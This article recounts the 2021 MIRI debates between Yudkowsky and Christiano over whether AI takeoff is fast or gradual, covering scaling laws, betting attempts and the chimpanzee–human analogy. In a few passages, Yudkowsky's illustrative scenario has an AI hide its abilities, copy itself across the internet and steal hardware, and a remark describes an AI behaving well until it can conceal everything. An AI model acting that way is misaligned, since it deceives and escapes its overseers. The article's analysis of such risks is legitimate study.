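# The 2021 MIRI–Christiano debates over whether a core of general intelligence arrives late and suddenly

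## The conversations and their background

The 2021 MIRI conversations are a series of written discussions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, hosted them on the chat service Discord between September and November 2021 and began publishing the logs that November. Much of the series is an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky expected someone to find a core of general intelligence late and with little warning. This core would be a compact set of cognitive mechanisms that works across very many domains, including ones outside its training. Christiano expected AI to become more general and more useful in many steps, with very large economic effects along the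 way.

The conversations were about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to vastly more than human capability. Christiano's view is called slow (or soft) takeoff and Yudkowsky's fast (or hard) takeoff. Christiano's takeoff is slow only relative to Yudkowsky's, since he had in mind a period in which annual world economic output doubles in four years, or grows about 19% a year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) puts the present doubling time at around 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year.

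### Earlier rounds, 2008 to 2018

By 2021, Yudkowsky had been having this argument for thirteen years. In November and December 2008 he debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. As Haggstrom (2013) describes it, they debated how likely it is that an AI better than people at building AIs would build a smarter one, which would build one smarter still, until within weeks or even hours the result could take over the world. They called this FOOM. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he compares UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people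 build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, on top of the few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input, and Engelbart's mouse did not give Engelbart a better brain. That seems a fair answer about Engelbart, but it leaves open whether an AI working on itself would also need those thousands of small insights. The two men debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the whole exchange as a book in 2013. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of scanned brains, and his version of gradualism lost some of its relevance as machine learning pulled ahead of brain scanning.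 By Alexander's account, Christiano then took over the gradualist side. Yudkowsky says in "Ngo and Yudkowsky", the opening log of the 2021 series, that systems like the language model GPT-3 turned out even simpler in design and broader in ability than he had argued to Hanson they would.

In between, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the quarrel into a question about rates of return. Suppose an AI spends some thinking on making itself a better thinker. How much thinking does it get back? He borrowed a quantity from reactor physics, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to through fission. If k is below one, a chain reaction dies away; if it is above one, the reaction grows exponentially. He then sketched what three values of a metaphorical k would mean for AI:

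- With k well below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for it is that returns on an amount of work w might grow only as log(w), so that reinvesting them yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. Put in w = 1,000 with natural logarithms and the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915: self-improvement stalls almost at once.
- With k slightly above one there is "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. AIs do a growing share of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up continuously, on a timescale that gives people some chance to react.
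- With k far above one, and a short delay between investment and return, there is an "intelligence explosion". The AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of much more hardware, and does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its return curve and say which historical facts would refute it, and he warned against arguing from supposedly similar events. His debate with Christiano did not follow this approach (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He complained that the discussion was shallow compared with his 2013 analysis, but he repeatedly used chimpanzees, aeroplanes and atomic piles as examples himself. Alexander also criticises him for this.

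The immediate cause of the 2021 debate was *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay that Christiano posted on his blog on 24 February 2018. It states the slow view as a prediction that could in principle be checked: there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argues that someone will usually manage a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone manages the thing itself. Most of the essay goes through possible arguments for a fast takeoff, with a short reply to each.

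### The people and the logs

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, represented the institute, and Soares moderated the opening conversations. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.) Richard Ngo worked on OpenAI's Futures team and Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Google's sister company. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra was a senior research analyst. Cotra had written the "biological anchors" report, which estimates when AGI might arrive by comparing the computing power available for training with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain does. Carl Shulman, a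 research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate. Jaan Tallinn, Beth Barnes and Rob Bensinger also took part, and Bensinger edited the series.

The participants knew each other's work well, and both sides took seriously the possibility that AI might end in catastrophe. The logs therefore contain no argument that AGI is impossible or centuries away.

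The editors fixed typos, added paragraph breaks and reordered some messages in the chat logs for clarity, but removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. The logs therefore still show people talking past each other, dropping threads and losing patience. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of his arguments as his "main" one, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. This makes him awkward to summarise, but the request is reasonable, and it is a good reason to treat his scenarios as illustrations unless he says otherwise.

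The central log began with Yudkowsky's response to "Takeoff Speeds", which Ngo had requested. Late in the afternoon of 14 September, Yudkowsky started "liveblogging" it, pasting in passages and typing objections underneath, and he continued for more than four hours. Christiano joined at 22:15 and proposed bets, and the two argued until after midnight. MIRI (2021) published the log on 22 November.

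MIRI's index gives dates and short summaries for all the conversations. These are the ones that bear on takeoff:

| Dates in 2021 | Main speakers | Matter relevant to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Deep and shallow problem-solving; what GPT-3 is |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Gains in AI capability; how governments will react |
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Commentary on "Takeoff Speeds" and the first live debate |
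| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each view predicts; more computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; scaling laws; economic effects |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | Open to all | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
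| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Shallow cognition and deep generality in science |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |

The index also includes an essay in dialogue form in which Yudkowsky attacks the biological anchors method, and Karnofsky's reply of 23 December. MIRI posted most of the material on several sites at once, including the forum LessWrong, and the argument continued in the comments. Some of the firmest forecasts, including the numerical ones about the mathematical olympiad, come from those comments.

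### Gradient descent, scaling laws and the AI of autumn 2021

Most of the AI systems mentioned in the logs learned by gradient descent. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. A training program runs examples through the network, computes a single number for how wrong the outputs were (the loss), and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process a very large number of times. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size.

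A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and geography, which nobody programs in. One dispute was over how deep this learning goes. Yudkowsky thought gradient descent memorises shallow patterns, at a far higher rate than evolution lays down genes, and he told Ngo he suspected that just adding more layers to GPT-3 would not produce an AGI.

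Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers use larger networks, more data and more computation. In the simplest form, L is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a small constant. If α is 0.08, a network a hundred times larger has a loss about 31% lower. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which researchers can extend to estimate the loss of models that nobody has built yet. This regularity fits Christiano's view that progress is gradual. But the loss is an average over all sorts of text, so its smooth decline does not show when a model will be able to do a particular task.

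The two men ran into this problem near the end of their first night. Christiano asked whether the scaling curves should look distinctive when a system reaches the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked whether the curves had jumped when transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, arrived. Christiano thought they had not really jumped, though he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said his view would not be much affected if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks and scaled much faster on some task that few people were yet measuring. That may well be true, but then a smooth curve on a familiar benchmark could not count heavily against his view.

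GPT-3 was a little over a year old. OpenAI had released it in 2020 with roughly a hundred times the parameters of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. Given an instruction or a few examples, it could translate, answer questions, summarise and write passable prose with no further training. Its output also contained contradictions and fabrications, and it made errors in reasoning of more than a few steps. Codex, a descendant trained further on program code, had come out in the summer of 2021. It could turn a plain English description into a short program, and in a demonstration it had built a simple asteroid game. Christiano called it "unquestionably a radically better tech demo" than earlier coding assistants, but still not useful. Yudkowsky had not tried it, but had seen programmers online who disagreed.

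They also kept returning to DeepMind's systems, including the game-players AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT was still more than a year away, and AI was a small industry by later standards. Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. In the last log of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he estimated that language modelling was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry.

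### Why the speed of takeoff mattered

The answer mattered to the participants mainly because it bore on how much warning there would be. If takeoff is slow, Alexander explains, it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns deadly. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level and see what goes wrong, and governments have time to get involved. But nobody is in control, since many companies and states are all pushing at once. In a fast takeoff, AGI may arrive while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away. Alignment theory then has to be ready beforehand, with no trial and error on the real system, and the outcome depends on whoever gets there first. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should probably work on policy and institutions as well as on the technical problem, but in a fast takeoff most of that effort comes too late to steer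 anything.

Ngo hoped, more specifically, that AIs would become good enough to help solve alignment before they became good enough to take over. This requires a gap between the two levels of ability that lasts long enough for someone to use it. Yudkowsky doubted there would be such a gap. He thought that solving alignment would itself take a very dangerous kind of AI, and that even if things went well, the first few groups with AGI would have between three months and two years before too many others had it too.

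Yudkowsky also doubted that people would use a warning if they got one. He cited Covid, when governments were alarmed but rich countries still stopped building vaccine factories once they had nearly enough for themselves. Early systems might also mislead their makers, because an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave until it can hide all of it. So when he granted that precursors of AGI might earn a lot of money for six months first, he added, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." When the last six months came up again later that night, Christiano replied that he cared a lot about them.

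Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about track records. Yudkowsky said that people who found gradualist essays convincing were repeatedly surprised, first by AlphaGo, then by GPT-3, then by AlphaFold 2. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020, had done badly, and that anyone who wants credit for being right has to state their predictions in advance.

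## What each side claimed and where they disagreed

The idea of a late core combines four claims that do not have to go together: the core is compact, someone will find it late, AI capability will jump when they do, and AI's effects on the world will jump too. Christiano's slow takeoff could still happen if a compact core were discovered, as long as the first AI to have one were feeble and took years to improve. Even if capability rose smoothly, Yudkowsky's abrupt ending could still happen if regulation kept the earlier systems out of the economy. Both men were also surer of some of these claims than of others, though they sound confident through most of the logs.

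Yudkowsky firmly believed that the core is compact. His evidence was that evolution produced humans by adding relatively few genes to an ape, and humans turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in design can produce much more generality, and he thought GPT-3 lacked that change. Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a core. He expected more layers, perhaps with a different loss, to bring language models to human level. When Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive AI would be the first to get hold of "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements sustain themselves, Christiano called such accounts "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on it.

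"Late" here means late in the sequence of AI's achievements, not late by the calendar. Yudkowsky saw no sign of the core of general intelligence in the systems of 2021 and thought the world would end soon after it appeared, but he had no strong view about how much AI would be built before then. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years and there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised, but not very, since people might get a long way with self-play and enormous datasets. Christiano expected AI to become general early, while it was still much weaker than a person, so nothing dramatic would happen when it did.

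Yudkowsky thought the jump in capability could take anywhere from hours to years. Christiano expected that around the time AI's output matched people's, AI would take something like a year, not weeks, to double its impact. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

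Yudkowsky was most confident about AI's economic effects. He thought it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before the world ended, and his central expectation was growth of about 5% a year until everyone died within the same few seconds. Christiano thought a year of 10% world growth before any such disaster was very likely. They also disagreed about how to describe the fast-takeoff view. "Takeoff Speeds" describes it as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, but Yudkowsky complained that he expected no period of 3,000% growth. He also objected when Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. This was a fair correction, because the impact comes sooner only relative to superintelligence. The date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on who is right, and slow-takeoff views usually put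 the large effects later, counting from 2021.

### The argument of "Takeoff Speeds"

Christiano's central argument is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. So incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

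The opening premise relies on Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version of a thing comes before the thing itself. The rule depends on many people wanting the thing, and on the worse version being easier to make and nearly as good. It is of little use for predicting a project that only one group is attempting, or a thing that is worthless until it is finished.

Christiano supported the premise about effects with an argument about money. If someone can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and would have made huge profits in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to weapons, since a rival who spent less but started sooner could use their military lead to seize the latecomer's property.

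The obvious reply is that generality might not come by degrees. Christiano discusses this as a universality threshold, the point at which a system can, given enough time, go on learning by itself to an arbitrarily high level. It is easy to picture an AI below the threshold as a person with a handicap that shrinks every year. On the day the handicap vanishes the AI becomes universal, and since it already matches people at everything else, takeoff follows at once. Christiano thought this picture was wrong because developers are trying to make useful systems. If universality is very useful, they will build it in as early as they can and give up speed or cheapness to get it. The first universal AI would then be slow or expensive, and well short of a person. (Evolution, on his account, had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in this way.)

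A reader on LessWrong restated this in terms of a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. On this view, developers push the frontier outward a little at a time, so a big improvement in every respect at once is unlikely. Christiano accepted the summary. He also believed that people could already have built universal AIs in 2018, but had not bothered because the results would be hopelessly slow. His argument did not depend on this claim, and Yudkowsky said he had no idea where the claim was leading.

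### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, in the sense that people could identify a precursor in retrospect, just as the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical. But he denied that AI's effects would therefore build gradually. He argued that technology produces cognition and cognition produces impact, and that either conversion can be very uneven.

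An AI might contain nineteen of the twenty ideas that matter and still not have 95% of the final system's intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though very little in it was new, if one counts all the ordinary machinery it shared with earlier software. An AI missing one idea may also fail to attract money, because its results are not the ones that persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling up.

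AI capability can also rise for years with hardly any effect on the world, because the world has thresholds of its own. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is more capable, but design time was no longer what delayed vaccines. An AI that can drive but can't persuade regulators to allow it won't put any cars on the road. If an AI can design tiny factories, but not ones good enough to do anything decisive, its operators may keep it in the laboratory because they know what kind of attention it would draw.

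Yudkowsky's remaining reason was self-improvement, where a small change in k, his 2013 measure of the feedback, can have an enormous effect. In a scenario he sketched, a company uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, including some help with building smaller AIs. The company sets the next version to work on itself, gets a substantially better one, and puts in ten times the computing power. The resulting AI is deeply general, unlike its shallow predecessors. It works out that it should hide its abilities, builds a copy elsewhere on the internet, steals hardware and goes on to become superintelligent. Its precursor had 95% of the code but very little of the impact. Yudkowsky meant this as a counterexample to an inference, not as a forecast.

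Yudkowsky also complained about the burden of proof. "Takeoff Speeds" treats smooth effects as the default and asks whether any argument for a jump is strong enough to overturn it. He asked how readers would receive an essay from a mirror universe that assumed a fast takeoff and looked for flaws in the arguments for a slow one. He said Christiano's conclusion requires a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to end the world, and requires people to find it at least four years before the more general kind. In Yudkowsky's view, the argument about universality shows only that the first universal AI will probably be weaker than a person, which he thought "very plausibly true". He did not think it shows that the AI will take another five years to get anywhere interesting after its owners give it a hundred times more computing power.

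The next day Yudkowsky also argued that Christiano's world has no "secrets" about AGI, using the investor Peter Thiel's word for useful truths that people could know but mostly don't. In that world, he said, everyone must see the path to AGI and how profitable it is. Otherwise somebody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. He did not rule that world out, but he thought it unlike most of the history of technology and said that anyone who felt sure of it needed to justify their confidence.

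### Christiano's replies

Christiano's best reply was that his argument concerned what earlier systems could do, not how much of the final design they contained. He had no strong view on whether they would contain 90% of it. He argued that if some AI can FOOM in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could FOOM in a month, and it would have done so first. This answers the case of the nineteen ideas, because a design that performs badly without the twentieth is not the slightly worse AI he had in mind. But it also makes his opening premise harder to defend. Almost anyone would grant that most of the parts exist beforehand. It is less clear that a system with nearly the same performance does, since a missing insight could prevent it.

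He defended the stronger premise by pointing to how many people work on important technologies. He said that individual AI projects get giant wins from a single trick all the time, but that the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He would not be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far less than $X, or even ten times $X in a case selected for its success. He would be very surprised if a team spent $1 billion and suddenly earned $100 billion a year, and even more surprised if a team spent $100 million and took over the world.

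Christiano partly conceded the point about thresholds in the environment. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and one day changed their minds. But he did not believe that regulation would delay every use of AI. He expected early gains in areas such as factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and thought it improbable that every jurisdiction would refuse them. Cotra added shipping logistics and hardware research to the list, and noted that Google was already using machine learning to allocate work among its own chips.

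Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that it might come only a month, or an hour, before.

Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how valuable the AI would already be once it had gone from 22 to 66 the year before. Christiano expected AI to become more valuable at every step, in many industries. Yudkowsky expected the economy to accept little input from AI comparable to chimpanzees, then to village idiots, then to "weird immigrants". Alexander thought Yudkowsky was making the more specific prediction about self-improvement, since he has to assume a long gap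 in which better AI contributes nothing, followed by superintelligence. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's claim about the economy, because there he at least named a cause for the gap.

### Cotra's version of the crux

Cotra stated the disagreement most clearly, on 21 September. Christiano had proposed measuring how long any given AI would take to FOOM without human help. He thought this time would fall along "a nice graph", perhaps halving every year. Cotra observed that the time is infinite for a weak enough system, because it would never FOOM. Yudkowsky thinks that when the time first becomes finite it will already be short, while Christiano thinks it will be long and then keep shrinking. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

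Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would FOOM even with 2^30 (about a billion) times longer to think, or that spending a quadrillion dollars on scaling it up would get it there. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would not FOOM, since it would just keep producing one web page after another. But he distinguished being smart enough to FOOM from wanting to, and thought the minimum ability needed for the question to make sense was probably not hard to reach. He expected that GPT-5, then hypothetical, would FOOM if asked to, but would take a long time.

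Some arithmetic shows why the first finite number matters so much. Let T(t) be the time that an AI built in year t would need to reach superintelligence by itself, and suppose T halves every year, so that T(t) = T₀ · 2^(−t). An AI that starts in year t finishes in year t + T(t). Waiting makes the AI faster but delays its start, and the earliest finish comes when T(t) = 1/ln 2, about 1.4 years, whatever the value of T₀. So on Christiano's curve, the first AI to reach superintelligence by itself takes more than a year to do it. An AI that could do it in two hours would arrive about thirteen years after one that needed two years, far too late to be first. For this reasoning to give a takeoff of one month, T would have to halve every three weeks. But if T falls straight from infinity to two hours, no slower AI could have started earlier, and the argument does not apply.

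The two forecasts overlap more than you would expect from the tone of the logs. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky thought going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours if it happened in the middle of a FOOM, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She said the longer figure was basically what Christiano believed. Yudkowsky agreed with her account of his view. She read him as having no firm opinion between two hours and two years, and Christiano as ruling out two hours. She thought much of the remaining disagreement was about the impact of earlier systems. Yudkowsky could imagine "strange half-genius systems" running around for two years, or three months, but he did not think anyone would let them build houses.

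### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement with bets, but he and Yudkowsky found very little to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language models and coding models in two, five and ten years, on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the sizes of industries, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

One obstacle to finding a bet was that both men forecast the near future by extending trends, so their predictions for the first several years looked the same. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world sharply starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Yudkowsky did expect some trends to break upwards, but he could not say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked Go as one of them. He therefore wanted Christiano to sell him cheap insurance against any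 of a large set of trends breaking. Christiano was happy to bet if someone could define how to count the breaks. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano would charge the same price as any good forecaster, in which case they would have nothing to disagree about.

Christiano described a sort of wager covering five questions, on each of which Yudkowsky would give a 20% chance that something crazy happens and Christiano would give 5%. If the questions are independent, the probability that nothing crazy happens on any of them is 0.95^5, or 77%, on Christiano's numbers and 0.8^5, or 33%, on Yudkowsky's. That outcome would therefore favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.4, while exactly one crazy event would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. Either result would have been useful but not overwhelming evidence. But the wager requires Yudkowsky to supply probabilities, and he answered "I don't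 think I know numbers" when Christiano explained why he liked betting about numbers.

The other problem was that evidence for the two views would arrive at different times. Evidence for the "Paulverse", a world that goes as Christiano expects, could appear early. Yudkowsky conceded that they would clearly be living in it if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels. Evidence for the "Eliezerverse", a world that goes as Yudkowsky expects, would come mostly near the end. If they bet on whether world output would grow 10% in a year before doom, Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings, because he would win only once everyone was dead.

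Yudkowsky and Christiano did look for earlier signs of who was right. Christiano said he would start to worry that Yudkowsky was right if AI looked very smart but added little value, or if the AI industry grew slowly. Cotra suggested that sharp upward breaks in how performance rises with model size would also count, and Christiano agreed. Yudkowsky predicted that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and passing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen to bet on that, but Yudkowsky then began to worry that someone would collect the data and Christiano would simply extrapolate the trend. They eventually found a real disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

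While looking for a disagreement, Cotra also misstated Yudkowsky's view. She argued that his predictions must diverge from those of mainstream forecasters at some point before 2030, and mentioned in passing that he put the chance of doom by then above two-thirds. Yudkowsky didn't correct her, but on 25 November Bensinger added a note to the log saying that Yudkowsky had never made this prediction. Cotra had inferred it from a half-joking 2017 bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200 in 2030 if the world still existed. She had misread the bet's even odds as two to one.

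The bet does not imply even a 50% forecast of doom. Ignoring inflation, anyone who could earn about 5.5% interest would have doubled the money in thirteen years and broken even without believing in doom at all. Yudkowsky had warned that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. In 2016 he wrote that nobody had good knowledge of the date, and that his own behaviour suggested he was planning for something between 8 and 40 years.

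### Track records

The lack of bets bothered Christiano because Yudkowsky kept bringing up times when gradualists had been surprised. Christiano replied that if their methods agree about every question before the end of the world, neither can have the better record. He admitted that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, such as papers with surprisingly large effects and laboratories failing to invest in scaling. But he thought he saw more evidence on the other side, and he wanted predictions in advance because he did not fully trust his own hindsight.

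Yudkowsky answered that Christiano could publish his view of the next five years without an opponent and get credit if it came true. Yudkowsky did not think it was enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 afterwards, and he credited Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, with predicting it. Christiano objected that his own forecasts would all sound boring. If he predicted that trends would rarely break and two out of twenty did, no one could tell whose view that supported unless Yudkowsky had also given a number.

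Both requests were reasonable, but Christiano had the stronger case here, because Yudkowsky was the one using the record as an argument. Yudkowsky's record on his favourite example was also less impressive than he made it sound. Before AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) gave it about a 20% chance of winning, and Yudkowsky did not disagree. He only grew nervous as the match approached, and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. He acknowledged that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he expected, and counted this as being wrong. That may be a reason to doubt smooth progress, but it does not show that he forecast well. Christiano later said in the comments that he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

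The dispute continued after the conversations ended. Jotto999 (2022) took up the complaint on LessWrong that May in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, and Christiano joined the long comment thread. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines how much weight Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve. It acknowledges that he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone and developed many of the original arguments, but it also identifies a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

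## Chimpanzees and humans

As far as anyone knows, general intelligence has appeared only once, in humans, and Yudkowsky relied on that case more than on any other. The human and chimpanzee lines separated some six or seven million years ago, and humans have since reached the Moon while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. "Takeoff Speeds" asks believers in a fast takeoff for canonical examples of a sudden jump. In his commentary, Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees first, then fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2, and then humans and chimpanzees again.

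### Few genes, many skills

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection can spread only so many gene variants through a population in a given time. Over a few million years it added a modest number of them to an ape, and the resulting species could do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which had helped its ancestors survive. Selection had favoured people who could chip hand axes, make water pouches and outwit other people. The same brain could also build a nuclear plant, once people had added inventions such as writing that needed no new genes. Yudkowsky therefore thought that some small changes to the design of a mind have very wide effects.

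On this account, building a nuclear plant requires so many unfamiliar skills that no species could evolve them one by one, so any species that can build one must have acquired many of them together. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact. He asked where one could find a primate that could drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate.

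The premise about genes holds up fairly well. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, but most of those differences do nothing. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that a population can replace one gene variant with a better one about every 300 generations. At 25 years per generation, the six million years since the two lineages split allow 800 replacements for the whole body. Most geneticists now consider this limit too strict, because selection can act on many variants at once. But even ten times Haldane's figure would be only 8,000 replacements, a small number for the change from an ape to a human who can do physics.

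The small number of genetic changes between chimpanzees and humans fits Yudkowsky's idea of a clever new mechanism, but it fits a bigger ape brain equally well. A tiny mutation that keeps brain cells dividing for longer makes a large change to the brain, just as a programmer can make a neural network ten times larger by typing one more zero.

### What evolution was selecting for

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano replied that evolution never selected animals for usefulness. Traits that are selected for improve gradually, while other traits can change abruptly. Apes that could do a little science would have had few extra offspring as a result, so selection did not raise their scientific ability step by step. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected them to find any very useful change early, while their systems were still weak.

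He also argued that this explanation limits what anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose that even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, there is a one in three chance of a human-style jump, because evolution does not select for usefulness. The jump can then be at most three times as likely if intelligence is special, so seeing it should shift the odds toward that view by at most a factor of three.

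Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance in reasoning that everything might go smoothly because developers will be doing something different from evolution. He wanted Christiano to say which curve of returns had produced humans, and how that curve would change with human engineers in charge. He also thought that theories built to explain away the few awkward facts available tend to deserve low prior probabilities. That warning fairly applies to the one-in-three figure, which needs a justification.

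*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims: human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, and developers, unlike evolution, will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. The essay then asks whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution missed it for millions of years, and Christiano needs a reason to think that developers won't miss something similar. One answer in the comments was that evolution selects for immediate benefit, and the beginnings of culture bring few extra offspring right away, whereas the beginnings of a useful AI ability benefit its developer immediately. This seems right for abilities that somebody is measuring, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

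### Elephants and dinosaurs

On 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would change if the step from chimpanzee to human had been mostly a matter of brain size. He said that would be a pretty different world, with intelligence less frightening. He found the idea so odd that he refused to believe Christiano held it until Christiano told him so. Christiano then said he would guess the difference was primarily brain size or number of neurons.

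Christiano pointed out that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds long before humans. Chimpanzees are also about as clever as any nonhuman animal. If the cause of human intelligence appeared only after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, it would be a strange coincidence that humans' closest relatives were already exceptional. He later widened "size" to include any "more of the same" change like those primates had recently been going through.

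Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, elephants weren't generally intelligent, since their brains are several times heavier than human ones. Dinosaurs were even harder to explain, because some extra brain uses only a small share of a very large body's energy. If larger brains predictably gave more intelligence, and intelligence was worth having, early dinosaurs should have evolved them long before any primate did. Cotra asked whether anyone had done the calculation. Yudkowsky described the graph he would draw but had no figures to hand.

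Christiano answered that elephants mostly need big brains to run big bodies, and that evolution often fails to produce traits an animal could sustain. Birds get more intelligence out of less energy than primates do, so small, intelligent brains that use little energy are possible, but primates never evolved them. Yudkowsky replied that elephants already had large skulls, so they could have added synapses (the connections between neurons) without the danger that large heads bring to human childbirth. By then, each man said he believed he had reduced the other's position to absurdity.

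Yudkowsky's own explanation was that extra brain tissue became worth having only after brains had better algorithms. He had made a similar point in 2013, when he read the growth of hominid brains as evidence of rising returns to brain size. Selection enlarges a brain until the benefit of a little more tissue equals the burden it adds. If brains then keep growing for millions of years, the benefit must have risen or the burden must have fallen. He presumed that better wiring had raised the benefit. But language and toolmaking would also raise it, since they give a clever animal more uses for its intelligence, and cooked food would reduce the burden.

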